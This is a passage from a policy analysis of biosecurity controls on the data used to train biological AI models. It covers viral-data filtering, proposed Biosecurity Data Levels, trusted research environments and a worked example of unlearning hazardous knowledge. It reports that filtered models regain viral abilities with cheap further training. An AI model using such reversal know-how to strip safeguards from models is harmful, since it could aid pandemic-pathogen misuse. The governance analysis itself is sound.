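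One of their tests compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. The score is a rank correlation, in which 1 means the model ranked the mutations in the same order as the laboratory did and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated. At 3 billion parameters, filtering out all viral proteins lowered the average score on 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124 and barely changed the score on other proteins. The gap widens with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral score rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it.

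The loss varied widely between viruses. Only the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, showed a statistically clear loss. Their score fell by 0.342, accounting for a little more than half of the total loss. In the influenza family, the score fell by only 0.018. The models had been best at retroviruses to begin with, and filtering cannot remove an ability that a model would not have gained anyway. Still, the experiment offers little reassurance to policymakers worried about pandemic influenza.

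Maiwald and colleagues cheaply restored the lost ability by training the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. The retrained models matched the unfiltered models' average scores at every size. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, which they price at $47 to $79. For predicting the effects of mutations, the cost works out to about $16 to $23 based on their figures. The cost rises with model size, but even a hundredfold increase would leave it below $8,000.

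These experiments measure how well a model understands viral proteins, and nobody knows how to convert such scores into the risk of a pandemic. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once and used a model family relatively weak on viruses. The basic result is still convincing because it agrees with what the makers of ESM3 found. Leaving data out weakens a model, and putting it back takes very little computing power, so the data is a much bigger obstacle to an attacker than the computing.

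### The five levels

Bloomfield and colleagues named Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) after biosafety levels, the grades of precaution that laboratories use when handling microbes. The two scales are otherwise unrelated, so an experiment at biosafety level 3 does not necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Example of the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|---|
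| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Most biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Virus genome sequences | Managed, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Measurements of how well viral proteins bind to the tissues of different species | Users with accredited identities |
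| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause illness and resist immunity or treatment | Transmission rates for different variants | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | How viruses from families that could cause human pandemics might become worse than known forms | Sequences annotated with changes shown to increase spread or severity | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, researchers would generally work inside a trusted research environment and would not receive a copy of the data.

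The levels cover only viruses. Data on the bacterium that causes anthrax would count as BDL-0, although al-Qaeda tried to develop anthrax as a weapon. The choice makes sense for a framework about pandemics, since anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, but it means that BDL-0 data may still be harmful.

The boundaries between the levels are also vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier American rules for asking scientists whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because people apply that standard differently. They then use the same phrase to define BDL-1 to BDL-4, this time for data expected to teach an AI system certain things, which is harder still to judge. A virologist may be able to predict what an experiment will do to a virus without knowing what a future model will learn from the results. For now, the levels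 are more useful for discussion than as rules. Bloomfield and colleagues call them preliminary and want experts to turn them into lists of virus families, data types and quantities.

### Whether measurements matter more than sequences

Functional data records what a biological sequence does. In a deep mutational scan, for example, researchers make thousands of slightly different versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. Bloomfield and colleagues place most functional data about dangerous viruses at higher levels than plain sequences. They reason that cells and bodies are too complicated for a model to predict how a virus will behave from its genome alone, so a model needs transmissibility measurements to learn to predict transmissibility.

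They question this assumption themselves. Several models already predict viral fitness, meaning how well a virus survives and multiplies, from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from large numbers of sequences, restricting the measurements will achieve less than they expect, and the levels will need revising.

The ESM3 and Evo 2 results come from removing sequences or structures, which belong to BDL-1, the lowest controlled level. They support restrictions at that level but provide little evidence about the levels where the proposed rules are strictest.

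A smaller experiment by Maiwald and colleagues comes closer. They took a 3-billion-parameter model whose training data had excluded viral proteins and trained it further on functional measurements. Measurements of non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral tests, and adding viral measurements raised this to 82%. On a separate set of viral tests, the figures were 33% and 51%.

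Viral measurements therefore helped, but much of the gain came from data that the BDL system would leave open. Measurements also did not fully replace sequences, since the unfiltered model stayed ahead by 0.063 after the same further training. This weakens the claim that functional data matters most, at least for predicting what a mutation does to a single protein. Measurements may matter far more for predicting transmission between people, which depends on the whole virus and its host. Researchers should test that with harmless stand-ins before Congress writes the claim into law.

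### Who would decide

Without common rules, each developer decides for itself what to restrict. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model trained on viruses, the open version of ESM3 excluded viral sequences and sequences from select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a US control list. The original Evo excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. No such exclusion is mentioned for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, but its public server refuses requests about certain viral proteins. The team behind Protein Set Transformer judged its own model to be low risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. That judgement may be right, but the team had an interest in reaching it because it wanted to release the model.

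Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a senior figure in the BDL project, told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky and have to guess. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to provide that guidance. Experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would sit on the board, write the rules and revise them regularly as the science changed. A laboratory would then follow these steps.

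1. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist classifies what the project will produce, ideally with a simple tool from the board.
2. An institutional or regional committee reviews the classification by a guaranteed deadline.
3. The board itself, or a group of its members, reviews the most worrying kinds of experiment.
4. A scientist or committee that disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

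Each step responds to a problem with existing oversight. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has written many of the rules for the science it funds and left universities to enforce them on their own staff. Bloomfield and colleagues think this gives too much power to people with an interest in the research. They also point to NIH committees that can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, with little chance of appeal. They do not specify how long the board's deadlines should be, though a deadline will help scientists only if it is short and the committee faces consequences for missing it.

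Classifying the data in advance lets scientists know the restrictions before they spend money on the experiment, and it prevents a rush to publish before anyone can object. But a project classified as BDL-1 might unexpectedly find a change that makes a virus spread faster, so the board would need a second check before publication, like the one RAND includes in its disclosure forms.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the rules could depend partly on how much data a project collects, which would spare small studies. However, ten laboratories could each publish a dataset just below any size limit, and a developer could combine them. To prevent this, the board would have to count related datasets together, including those it had already allowed.

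The rules would cover both privately and publicly funded laboratories. This is the largest departure from American practice, in which most such rules apply only to institutions that accept federal grants. It is also likely to cause the hardest legal fight, since a company that paid for its own experiment could argue that the government was suppressing its speech. Nuclear secrecy law also covers private work, and the BDL system would be much narrower and would let qualified scientists use the data. However, biology has no comparable tradition of secrecy.

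### Only new data

The restrictions would apply only to data that scientists create after the rules take effect. Bloomfield and colleagues do not propose to withdraw data that is already public. An attempt to do so would probably fail because laboratories and companies around the world have copies.

This makes the proposal realistic but limits what it can protect. Most of the sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to restore their models' abilities are public and would stay public. An attacker with an existing filtered model and a few dozen dollars could still repeat much of the experiment. Restricting new genomes from well-studied families would add little, because a model can learn most of the same patterns from the old genomes.

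New restrictions could achieve more where little data exists yet. A large study of which mutations help a virus spread would be expensive, few laboratories could do it, and there might be no public substitute for its data. If access to the results were restricted, a model's developer could expect the ability to identify such mutations to remain scarce for some time. How long would depend on whether models learn to predict the results without the experiment, an uncertainty that applies to functional data in general.

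This scarcity is the proposal's main appeal for open-weight developers. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that releasing a model openly is less worrying if the data needed to retrain it for harm is well controlled, and that developers may then need simpler safeguards. The argument fits the experiments with filtered language models, where O'Brien and colleagues expected attackers to find the filtering hard to reverse without a good corpus. Although secrecy and openness usually conflict, keeping a small amount of data secret could allow more openness about models.

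The argument is strongest for a model that never learned the restricted material, since harmless text can sometimes restore what a model has unlearned. Even such a model would be protected only while the data stayed under control. If one copy leaked, every open model that relied on the data being unavailable would become easier to misuse. Bloomfield and colleagues' case for open release is therefore reasonable for abilities that depend on rare measurements, but it does not justify releasing a model whose only safeguard is that a popular dataset remains private.

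Maiwald and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that controlling the data or the models may also be necessary. They were encouraged that a model needed data from a virus family to perform well on that family and did not readily learn it from others. They treated their own finding as an information hazard and withheld their models, the filtered data and the code for the further training. Two of them, Maiwald and Oliver Crook, helped write the BDL proposal, though several of their results complicate the case for it.

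BDL labels could also help developers who filter their training data. A developer could exclude every dataset above a chosen level without hiring virologists to read it, which would especially help small companies. As with the nuclear labels, an attacker could learn from the labels which data experts fear most, but in this case the attacker could not easily access that data.

### What the rules would have meant in January 2020

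The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but raises the most practical objection to it. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March.

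Much of that work would probably have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. It included measurements of how changes in the virus's spike protein affect its binding to human cells and its ability to evade antibodies. Both vaccine designers and people trying to make the virus more dangerous need this information.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and want policymakers to lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". According to the blog post, however, an expert panel would have had to make this decision before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, perhaps before the panel had met. A delay of a few weeks could have slowed vaccines, tests and the forecasts that guided early public health measures.

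The first genome would have been less of a problem than the functional studies. As a plain sequence, it would have fallen under BDL-1, where access is managed but not closed. A repository that was already running could have registered users within minutes. But because coronaviruses had caused a deadly outbreak in 2003, the strictest rules could have applied to functional studies of the new virus from the first day, while the exemption would have had to wait for a decision.

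The restrictions could instead lapse as soon as an unfamiliar virus is reported to be spreading between people, and the board would have to act to restore them. Some data on small outbreaks would become public unnecessarily, but that would probably do less harm than losing a month at the start of a pandemic.

No version of the exemption can be undone, however. Scientists have published an enormous amount about the COVID-19 virus since 2020, and a model can train on that work long after the emergency is over. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that restored abilities carried over to a related species that the researchers had left out of the training data. An exemption for one coronavirus may therefore weaken controls on its close relatives too. The exemption is still worthwhile in a pandemic, but the system would then protect least well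 against the kinds of virus that had most recently caused one.

Scientists also need data between outbreaks, when they try to develop vaccines for a virus family before one of its members starts to spread. No exemption covers a disease that does not yet exist, so their access to data would depend on how fast the committees work.

### The case for open data

AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI in biology, learned from open data. According to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), it learned from the structures of roughly 150,000 proteins and can now predict those of hundreds of millions. The structures came from the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can use without first justifying the need to a committee.

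Virology may have even more to gain. Viruses change so quickly that scientists often cannot identify a new one's proteins by comparing them with known proteins. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces the LucaVirus model, presents AI as a way around this problem. It also notes that biosafety concerns have held back the use of general biological models in virology. Excluding virus data makes a model less useful to attackers, but also to scientists trying to work out what a new virus does.

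*The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that inaccessible datasets leave outsiders uncertain about what a model can do. An evaluator who cannot obtain BDL-4 data, for example, cannot easily test how much more dangerous a model would become after training on it. To allow such tests, the board would have to give access to independent testers as well as to scientists who want to develop treatments.

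Bloomfield and colleagues accept much of this. They warn governments against putting up barriers lightly and place the vast majority of biological data in BDL-0. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to restricted data, but that people should not post it where nobody can tell who downloads it. The framework aims to restrict only the most dangerous functional data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an interview about it on The Cognitive Revolution.

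BDL-1 goes further than that aim suggests. It covers sequences from any virus that infects an animal, a plant or a fungus, including viruses that farmers and food inspectors deal with every day. The access requirements would be light, but a student who can now download a wheat virus sequence anonymously would have to register. The results of Maiwald and colleagues offer a reason to cover fewer viruses. In their 650-million-parameter model, removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses, 0.11% of the entries, produced almost two-thirds of the loss on viral proteins that came from removing 42 times as many entries. A narrower rule would be a better place to start, though it might need widening later because broader filtering had a larger extra effect in bigger models.

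Clear rules might also make data easier to use. By 2019, biologists had more than 1,700 databases, with different formats and terms of access. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that this confusion blocks useful research and leaves dangerous data unevenly protected. Bloomfield and colleagues expect common standards to improve the quality of data for legitimate users. That benefit is plausible, but a government could standardise its databases without restricting any of them.

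### Data that crosses borders

A national rule cannot stop laboratories in other countries from publishing datasets that are then available everywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They hope governments will see a shared interest in this, since no country gains from spreading the ability to design pathogens.

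This may be optimistic at a time when governments increasingly treat biological data as an asset in their rivalry. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence and foreign policy outlet, China regularly imports data from US public repositories such as GenBank, the main archive of genetic sequences in the US. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe China's own National GeneBank as the most advanced example of a country managing its biological data as national security infrastructure. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of some advanced laboratory instruments because of the data that rivals could generate with them. A Chinese official could easily see an American proposal for pathogen data controls as part of the same rivalry.

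Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that a small number of laboratories hold most pathogen sequence and function data, under varying controls. If the few governments responsible for those laboratories adopted compatible rules for BDL-3 and BDL-4, they could cover much of the most sensitive new work without waiting for a treaty. The same approach would not work for BDL-1, because laboratories almost everywhere can now sequence a virus.

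A partial agreement would also give companies that disliked the rules an incentive to run their experiments in countries without them, as Bloomfield and colleagues warn. Countries in the agreement could refuse to fund or buy from such a company, but they could not stop it from posting its results.

### Federal plans to pool data

While Bloomfield and colleagues want to hold back a small part of biological data, the US government is trying to make more of its data available for AI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy is to combine federal scientific data and computing power so that researchers can use them to train AI models. Biology is one of the many sciences the mission covers.

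A Senate bill from June 2026 would do something similar for biology alone. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) reports that the bill would have the Secretary of Energy set up a single point of entry to high-quality biological data, especially data the government manages or funds. Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, presented it as a way to speed up biotechnology, keep existing privacy protections and prevent China from exploiting American data.

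These plans could make the problem worse or easier to manage. Cleaning and combining datasets makes them more useful to every user, so a pool of well-organised virus measurements would be more dangerous than the same measurements in 50 incompatible databases. But a single entry point is a convenient place to check users and keep records. If the Department of Energy assigned each dataset a BDL before adding it, the government could test the system on its own data without first winning a legal dispute over private laboratories. It would also learn how often experts disagree about a classification, which nobody knows yet.

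### Adoption by late 2026

No funder, repository or legislature appears to have adopted the BDL system. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that the United States had no federal framework for assessing the dual-use risks of biological training data. They recommend standard risk levels, a central federal office for biological data and faster access for accredited researchers. They also want the NIH to extend its controls on human genetic data to more of the biological data that AI developers use. Much of this resembles the BDL proposal, which they cite, but they do not call for a Pathogen Data Board. They add a requirement that developers of the most advanced models disclose which categories of biological data they trained on.

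Congress has paid more attention to synthetic DNA than to pathogen data. Fortune (2026) reported that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in February. The bill would make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers, and would require a review of gaps in the government's biosecurity powers. That review could cover training data, but the screening rules would not affect what scientists publish.

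The White House has moved slowly on the related issue of dangerous experiments. A May 2025 executive order called for a new policy on high-risk biological research and a strategy for overseeing research that receives no federal funding. By August 2026 the responsible office had published neither. Rules that cover private laboratories are central to the BDL proposal, and the strategy would have been the most obvious place to start on them.

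If Congress does not act, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could write a first version of the rules for its own grantees, as it did for genetic engineering in the 1970s. This would leave out private companies and put a funder back in charge of oversight, both of which they want to avoid. But it would cover a large share of American virology, and a grant condition is much easier to revise than a law if the first set of levels turns out to be wrong.

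## Secure environments: using data without taking a copy

Any controlled dataset becomes harder to protect once approved users have their own copies. This is why Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to use the most hazardous pathogen data inside trusted research environments, secured computing facilities where approved users analyse data without taking a copy. Users send their programs to the data, and the facility checks the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with medical records. A developer could in principle bring a model to such a facility and use the forget set there to remove hazardous knowledge, without taking a copy. But the facility would then have to check a trained model, which is much harder than checking a table of statistics.

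### Studying records that nobody opens

OpenSAFELY, built for England's health service during the COVID-19 pandemic, covers the family-doctor records of more than 99% of the country's population. Its software runs in the data centres of the companies that already store the records. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*, describe how a study works.

1. The researcher writes a program for the analysis and tests it on dummy data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones.
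2. The researcher submits the program through a website that keeps a public log of all code anyone runs on the real data.
3. The program runs on the real records, and the researcher sees only combined results, such as tables and graphs.
4. Reviewers check by hand any results the researcher wants to publish, and release only those that are safe.

Most trusted research environments are less strict than OpenSAFELY and let researchers view the prepared data through a remote desktop, but not download it. OpenSAFELY's design makes some work slower, because dummy data don't reproduce the relationships between real variables and researchers can't use them to judge whether a study is feasible. But the researchers' programs contain nothing private, so OpenSAFELY can require them to be published. All 59 papers completed on the platform by January 2024 shared their code, compared with fewer than 0.5%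 of papers in medical research generally.

A few insiders still need more access. According to *Factors associated with severe COVID-19 in immunocompromised subgroups in England*, a June 2026 study, some OpenSAFELY developers and senior researchers can use the underlying tables, which omit names and other direct identifiers, when building the tools requires it. A forget-set custodian would likewise have to vet its own engineers.

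The United States has similar facilities. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, which pools patient records in a secure enclave, as evidence that the approach can handle large projects, though not yet large AI training runs. All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health and genetic data from volunteers, has three access tiers. Anyone can browse summary statistics in the public tier. The registered tier holds data on individual participants, and the controlled tier adds genetic data and more detailed personal information. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* notes that the programme requires an agreement with the user's institution as well as a code of conduct for the user. The agreement gives the institution a reason to supervise its staff.

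### The Five Safes

Trusted research environments usually organise their checks using a framework called the Five Safes. Bloomfield and colleagues adapt it to pathogen data, and a custodian could also adapt it to a forget set.

| Part | Example from health research | Possible check for a forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | All of Us requires an agreement with the user's institution | Confirm the identity and employer of every engineer on the project |
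| Safe projects | An NIH committee compares the proposed study with the uses participants agreed to | Ask which model the developer will treat and whether it will release the parameters |
| Safe data | OpenSAFELY leaves out doctors' free-text notes | Supply 30 documents instead of the whole corpus |
| Safe settings | OpenSAFELY users run programs remotely and cannot open the records | Disconnect the machines from the internet |
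| Safe outputs | Reviewers check tables and graphs by hand | Test whether the treated model can reproduce the texts |

Making the data itself safer is harder with a forget set than with health records. A health service can remove names and keep most of the records' scientific value, but the hazardous content of a forget set is the part the developer needs. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest storing summaries of genetic sequences instead of the sequences themselves where possible. Something similar may work for text, since Pal and colleagues got most of the unlearning effect from key words alone. The key words without their surrounding sentences would be much less useful to a thief.

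### Waiting for a committee

The NIH's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which links people's genetic data to their health information, is a large-scale example of controlled access. A senior scientist describes the planned research, an official at the scientist's institution signs the request, and an NIH committee decides whether the plan fits the conditions attached to the data. Approval lasts a year and is renewable. Most users can then download the files, so dbGaP is mainly useful as an example of how to choose users.

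NIH and researchers report very different waits for data. NIH's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data* puts the average committee review at two weeks. Learned, Durbin and colleagues, who were collecting childhood cancer data from several repositories including dbGaP, reported in *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019) that a straightforward request took two to three months and a complicated one up to six. In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, 30 of 80 dbGaP users got their first data in under three months and another 30 in three to four months.

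Both accounts can be accurate, because the NIH's two weeks start only after the institution has signed, which may require a review by its lawyers. Averages can also hide slow cases. At a British portal for dementia research, committees took a median of 28 days but a mean of 40, according to *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal*. A developer with a release date may not be able to wait six months, so a forget-set custodian should publish the whole time from application to first use, including the slowest cases.

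Bloomfield and colleagues also report complaints that some NIH decisions seem arbitrary, obscure or aimed at unpopular research. However, NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, updated in March 2026, says that the committee gives a reason for every rejection. Common reasons are mundane, such as an inadequate ethics approval letter or the wrong person listed as IT director. The refusal that Learned and colleagues describe also came with a reason, which was that the data were supposed to move to a cloud platform. The data were still missing from that platform 14 months later.

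A more serious complaint concerns vague standards. *Don't Even Go There*, a City Journal opinion piece by a geneticist, says that the NIH refused or withdrew data for studies of intelligence, education and health because it considered such work "stigmatizing". The geneticist could find no regulation that banned research on those grounds. Applicants may also face different voting rules. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of people who serve on data access committees around the world, found that 41% of committees required unanimity and another 41% a majority. The same request could therefore pass one committee and fail another, even if the members of both held the same range of opinions.

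The process also gives some people access they should not have. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026) reports at least 63 cases since 2007 in which NIH genetic data went to the wrong people, was used for an unapproved purpose or became vulnerable to theft. The agency approved more than 92,000 requests over the same period, so the known failure rate is below one in a thousand. The true rate may be higher, because a federal watchdog found that the NIH lacked the resources to monitor all the downloads.

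In one case, a professor asked the NIH for children's brain data to study differences between the sexes. He and several collaborators then used it for a paper on ancestry and intelligence. One of them had earlier described the stated topic in an email as "a sneaky way" to get the data. The professor denied misleading the NIH. He had analysed the files on a home computer and could not say for certain whether a collaborator had copied them. In another case, a researcher in China got restricted data by faking an affiliation with an American university.

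A secure environment would have kept the files off the home computer, and a log might have shown that the analysis did not match the proposal. The environment would not have exposed the false affiliation, so it still needs good checks on users.

### Four levels of checks

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) matches the checks on users to the risk of the tool they want to use, with riskier tools requiring further checks on top of those for less risky ones. NTI, the nonprofit that published the framework in January, designed it for AI tools rather than datasets, but most of its questions about users would also suit a forget set.

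| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full tool | What the provider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Nothing |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Email address or phone number, and a link to a relevant institution or group |
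| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to avoid existing immunity | Users who also have a reason to need it | Identity, by call or official document; a place in the scientific community; safety training if available |
| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Users with a specific project that requires it | Project plans, for example through grant documents or a colleague at the institution |

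Someone who only queries a tool through an online interface faces the checks for the level below, because the provider can monitor and stop them. A custodian could similarly apply lighter checks to developers who work inside its facility than to those who take the texts away. But it should be cautious, because a treated model that a developer takes out of the facility may still contain some of what it learned from the texts.

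SecureBio's request form for the WMDP biology papers roughly matches level 2, while newly written accounts of hazardous methods would require level 4. Even level 4 is less strict than the checks many DNA companies make before filling a dangerous order, which often include signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Most AI companies have no such officer, so a custodian would need to find someone else at the company to take responsibility.

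Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about fairness, because tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, especially in developing countries. The NIH's rules have a similar effect, since only permanent staff at about the level of a professor or senior researcher can apply, and students and postdoctoral researchers have to work under them. A forget-set custodian that copied this rule could exclude many of the small teams that release open-weight models. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated system, to judge unusual cases. That would be fairer to volunteers, but it would also give a persuasive impostor a better chance of getting access.

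Scientists also need a reason to put their work under controlled access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that universities have only recently begun to reward researchers for releasing software openly. Most committees would give little credit for a managed release, and the researcher would also have to pay for years of hosting. A custodian could take over the hosting, but universities would have to change how they reward managed releases.

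### An unlearning run from start to finish

Suppose a small company wants to remove hazardous virology knowledge from an open-weight model with eight billion parameters before releasing it. A custodian holds 30 restricted documents, newly written by specialists and clearer than anything publicly available. No custodian appears to let companies use such documents without taking a copy yet, but the health facilities and the unlearning experiments suggest how this could work.

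The company first applies with a plan for the run. The custodian carries out the level 4 checks, and the two sign an agreement tailored to the request, as IBBIS does with scientists. Before any work begins, the agreement has to set the conditions for taking the model out. Otherwise the company could pay for a run and then learn that the custodian will not release the model.

The engineers then test their code on harmless texts in the same format, as OpenSAFELY users do with dummy data. They could use the WMDP consortium's sets on economics or law. These tests would catch most programming errors but would not show which settings work best for virology, so the company would need several runs on the real texts. The custodian could run an agreed list of settings and return only the test scores.

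When the company is ready to load its model, neither side wants to expose what it owns. A thief who copied a closed model's parameters could use the model indefinitely without paying or obeying the owner's rules. Theft matters less to a company that plans to publish its parameters, although it might not want them to leak before the hazardous knowledge is removed. The custodian doesn't want the company's engineers to read the texts.

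Confidential computing addresses part of this conflict. Special hardware keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's administrator cannot read them. The hardware can also produce a signed record of which program it is running. The company and the custodian could both inspect the program in advance, check the record, and then give only that program the keys to the parameters and the texts.

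Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this hardware is expensive, difficult to integrate and not widely available to academic researchers. They also describe keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project as an unsolved problem that "may be very difficult or impossible". One difficulty is that encryption protects the data only inside the machine. The program has to decrypt the texts to train on them, and an error message or the finished model could reveal some of their content. Engineers also often need to look at the data when a run fails.

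The facility also needs enough computing power, but a short run needs little. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the company trains on its 30 documents 20 times, as Pal and colleagues did. If each document has 10,000 tokens and the company adds an equal amount of retain text, the run processes 12 million tokens.

6 × 8 billion × 12 million ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

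An H100 chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish the run in about 24 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters would take about 50 chip-hours and need at least 25 such chips just to hold it in memory. Many facilities could manage the first run, but the second would require a well-equipped one.

Suppressing the knowledge throughout pretraining, as Glarou and Jaggi did, would take far more computation, because the whole pretraining run would have to happen where the restricted texts are. For a model like those of O'Brien and colleagues, it would take about 40,000 times as much as the short run. Bloomfield and colleagues say that large training runs may require special computing clusters or partnerships with the biggest cloud companies.

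While the model trains, an audit log records who ran which program on which data, with digital signatures that make later changes visible. This is especially useful for unlearning, because changing one minus sign in a gradient ascent program would train the model to reproduce the restricted documents. The log would record that change, but someone has to read the program before the model leaves the secure environment. Publishing the code, as OpenSAFELY does, would also let outsiders look for mistakes. Bloomfield and colleagues note that logging works only if every tool and storage system is included, and that people often resist the extra administration.

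### Letting the model leave

A reviewer can check a table of hospital admissions by reading it, but nobody can tell what a model contains by reading its eight billion parameters. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, which other people can then extract. Unlearning should make this less likely, since it trains the model away from the texts. But if the treated model assigns a sentence a much lower probability than the original did, an attacker with both versions could infer that the sentence was in the forget set. This could confirm a guess about a hazardous method even if the model never reproduced it.

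Before releasing the model, the custodian could give it the first half of each restricted document and see whether it completes the rest. The custodian could also compare the model's predictions on these documents with its predictions on similar documents left out of the run. An unusual difference would suggest that the parameters retain information from particular documents. These checks can find a leak but cannot prove that none exists, and once the company publishes the parameters, attackers can keep trying new ways to extract the restricted text.

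Another option is differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can change the parameters and adds random noise to hide its remaining influence. Bloomfield and colleagues cite early work on it as a way to prevent the extraction of training data. It might suit a large forget set, since broad suppression doesn't depend on any particular paper. A set of only 30 documents is practical for experts to review, but enough noise to hide each one could also drown out the effect of the others.

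Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of raw parameters from any model trained on highly hazardous data. Taken literally, this would defeat the purpose of the unlearning run, because the company wants to publish the treated model. They also mention safety evaluations before "model extraction", so they apparently expect some models to leave, but they do not discuss unlearning. A custodian would need a specific exception, with a limit on how much recoverable information it would accept, but there is no agreed way to measure that yet.

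As with nuclear knowledge, a secure facility looks better suited to testing models than to removing knowledge from them. The company could do the unlearning on its own machines with public proxy data, then bring only a copy of the model into the facility, where the custodian would destroy it after the tests. The company would still have to trust the facility with the model's parameters, but no model trained on the restricted texts would leave. If the model failed, the company would know that its proxy data was inadequate, though it might not learn from the scores alone how to improve the data.

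### Costs and who pays

Computing would be a small part of the cost of a short run. Maiwald and colleagues use a rate of about $4 an hour for an H100 in their estimates. At that rate, the training itself would cost less than $2 for the eight-billion-parameter model and around $200 for the trillion-parameter model, though secure hardware and repeated attempts would raise both figures.

Secure environments are expensive to set up and run. In NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), Susan Tapert, a professor at the University of California San Diego, says her university was quoted about $100,000 to set up a secure enclave that meets the agency's requirements and $80,000 a year to run it, or $500,000 over the first five years. She adds that setup typically takes 8 to 12 months. These figures are for analysing health data, and a facility for large AI models would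 need much more computing equipment.

If ten universities each built an enclave at that price, together they would spend $5 million in five years. Tapert proposes that the NIH host a shared enclave, or that a single site maintain one and give collaborators secure access. Sharing makes even more sense for forget sets, because few developers would need the enclave at any one time and every extra site would hold another copy of the texts.

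However, a single host can also charge too much. Learned and colleagues had permission to analyse just under 900 cancer samples on a hospital's cloud platform, but the first estimate was that this could cost more than $50,000. They could not take the data elsewhere, so they had little choice but to negotiate, and they eventually got a lower price for a pilot. A custodian with the only good forget set would have the same bargaining power, so its funders should limit its fees.

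Public funders already cover much of the cost of controlled health data. According to NIH's *Supporting Statement A*, approved researchers receive genetic data without charge. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) wants NIH to provide lasting support for the people who maintain the data, audit its use and review requests. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build a secure platform, and usage fees could then cover part of its running costs. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders give developers who follow suitable access rules free or cheap computing to host their tools.

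Usage fees alone would be a poor way to fund a forget-set facility, because the small open-weight developers who most need it have the least money. Public or charitable money could cover the fixed costs of security and review, and fees could cover the computing each developer uses. A small developer could then afford a short run, and a company that wanted thousands of chips for pretraining would pay for them itself.
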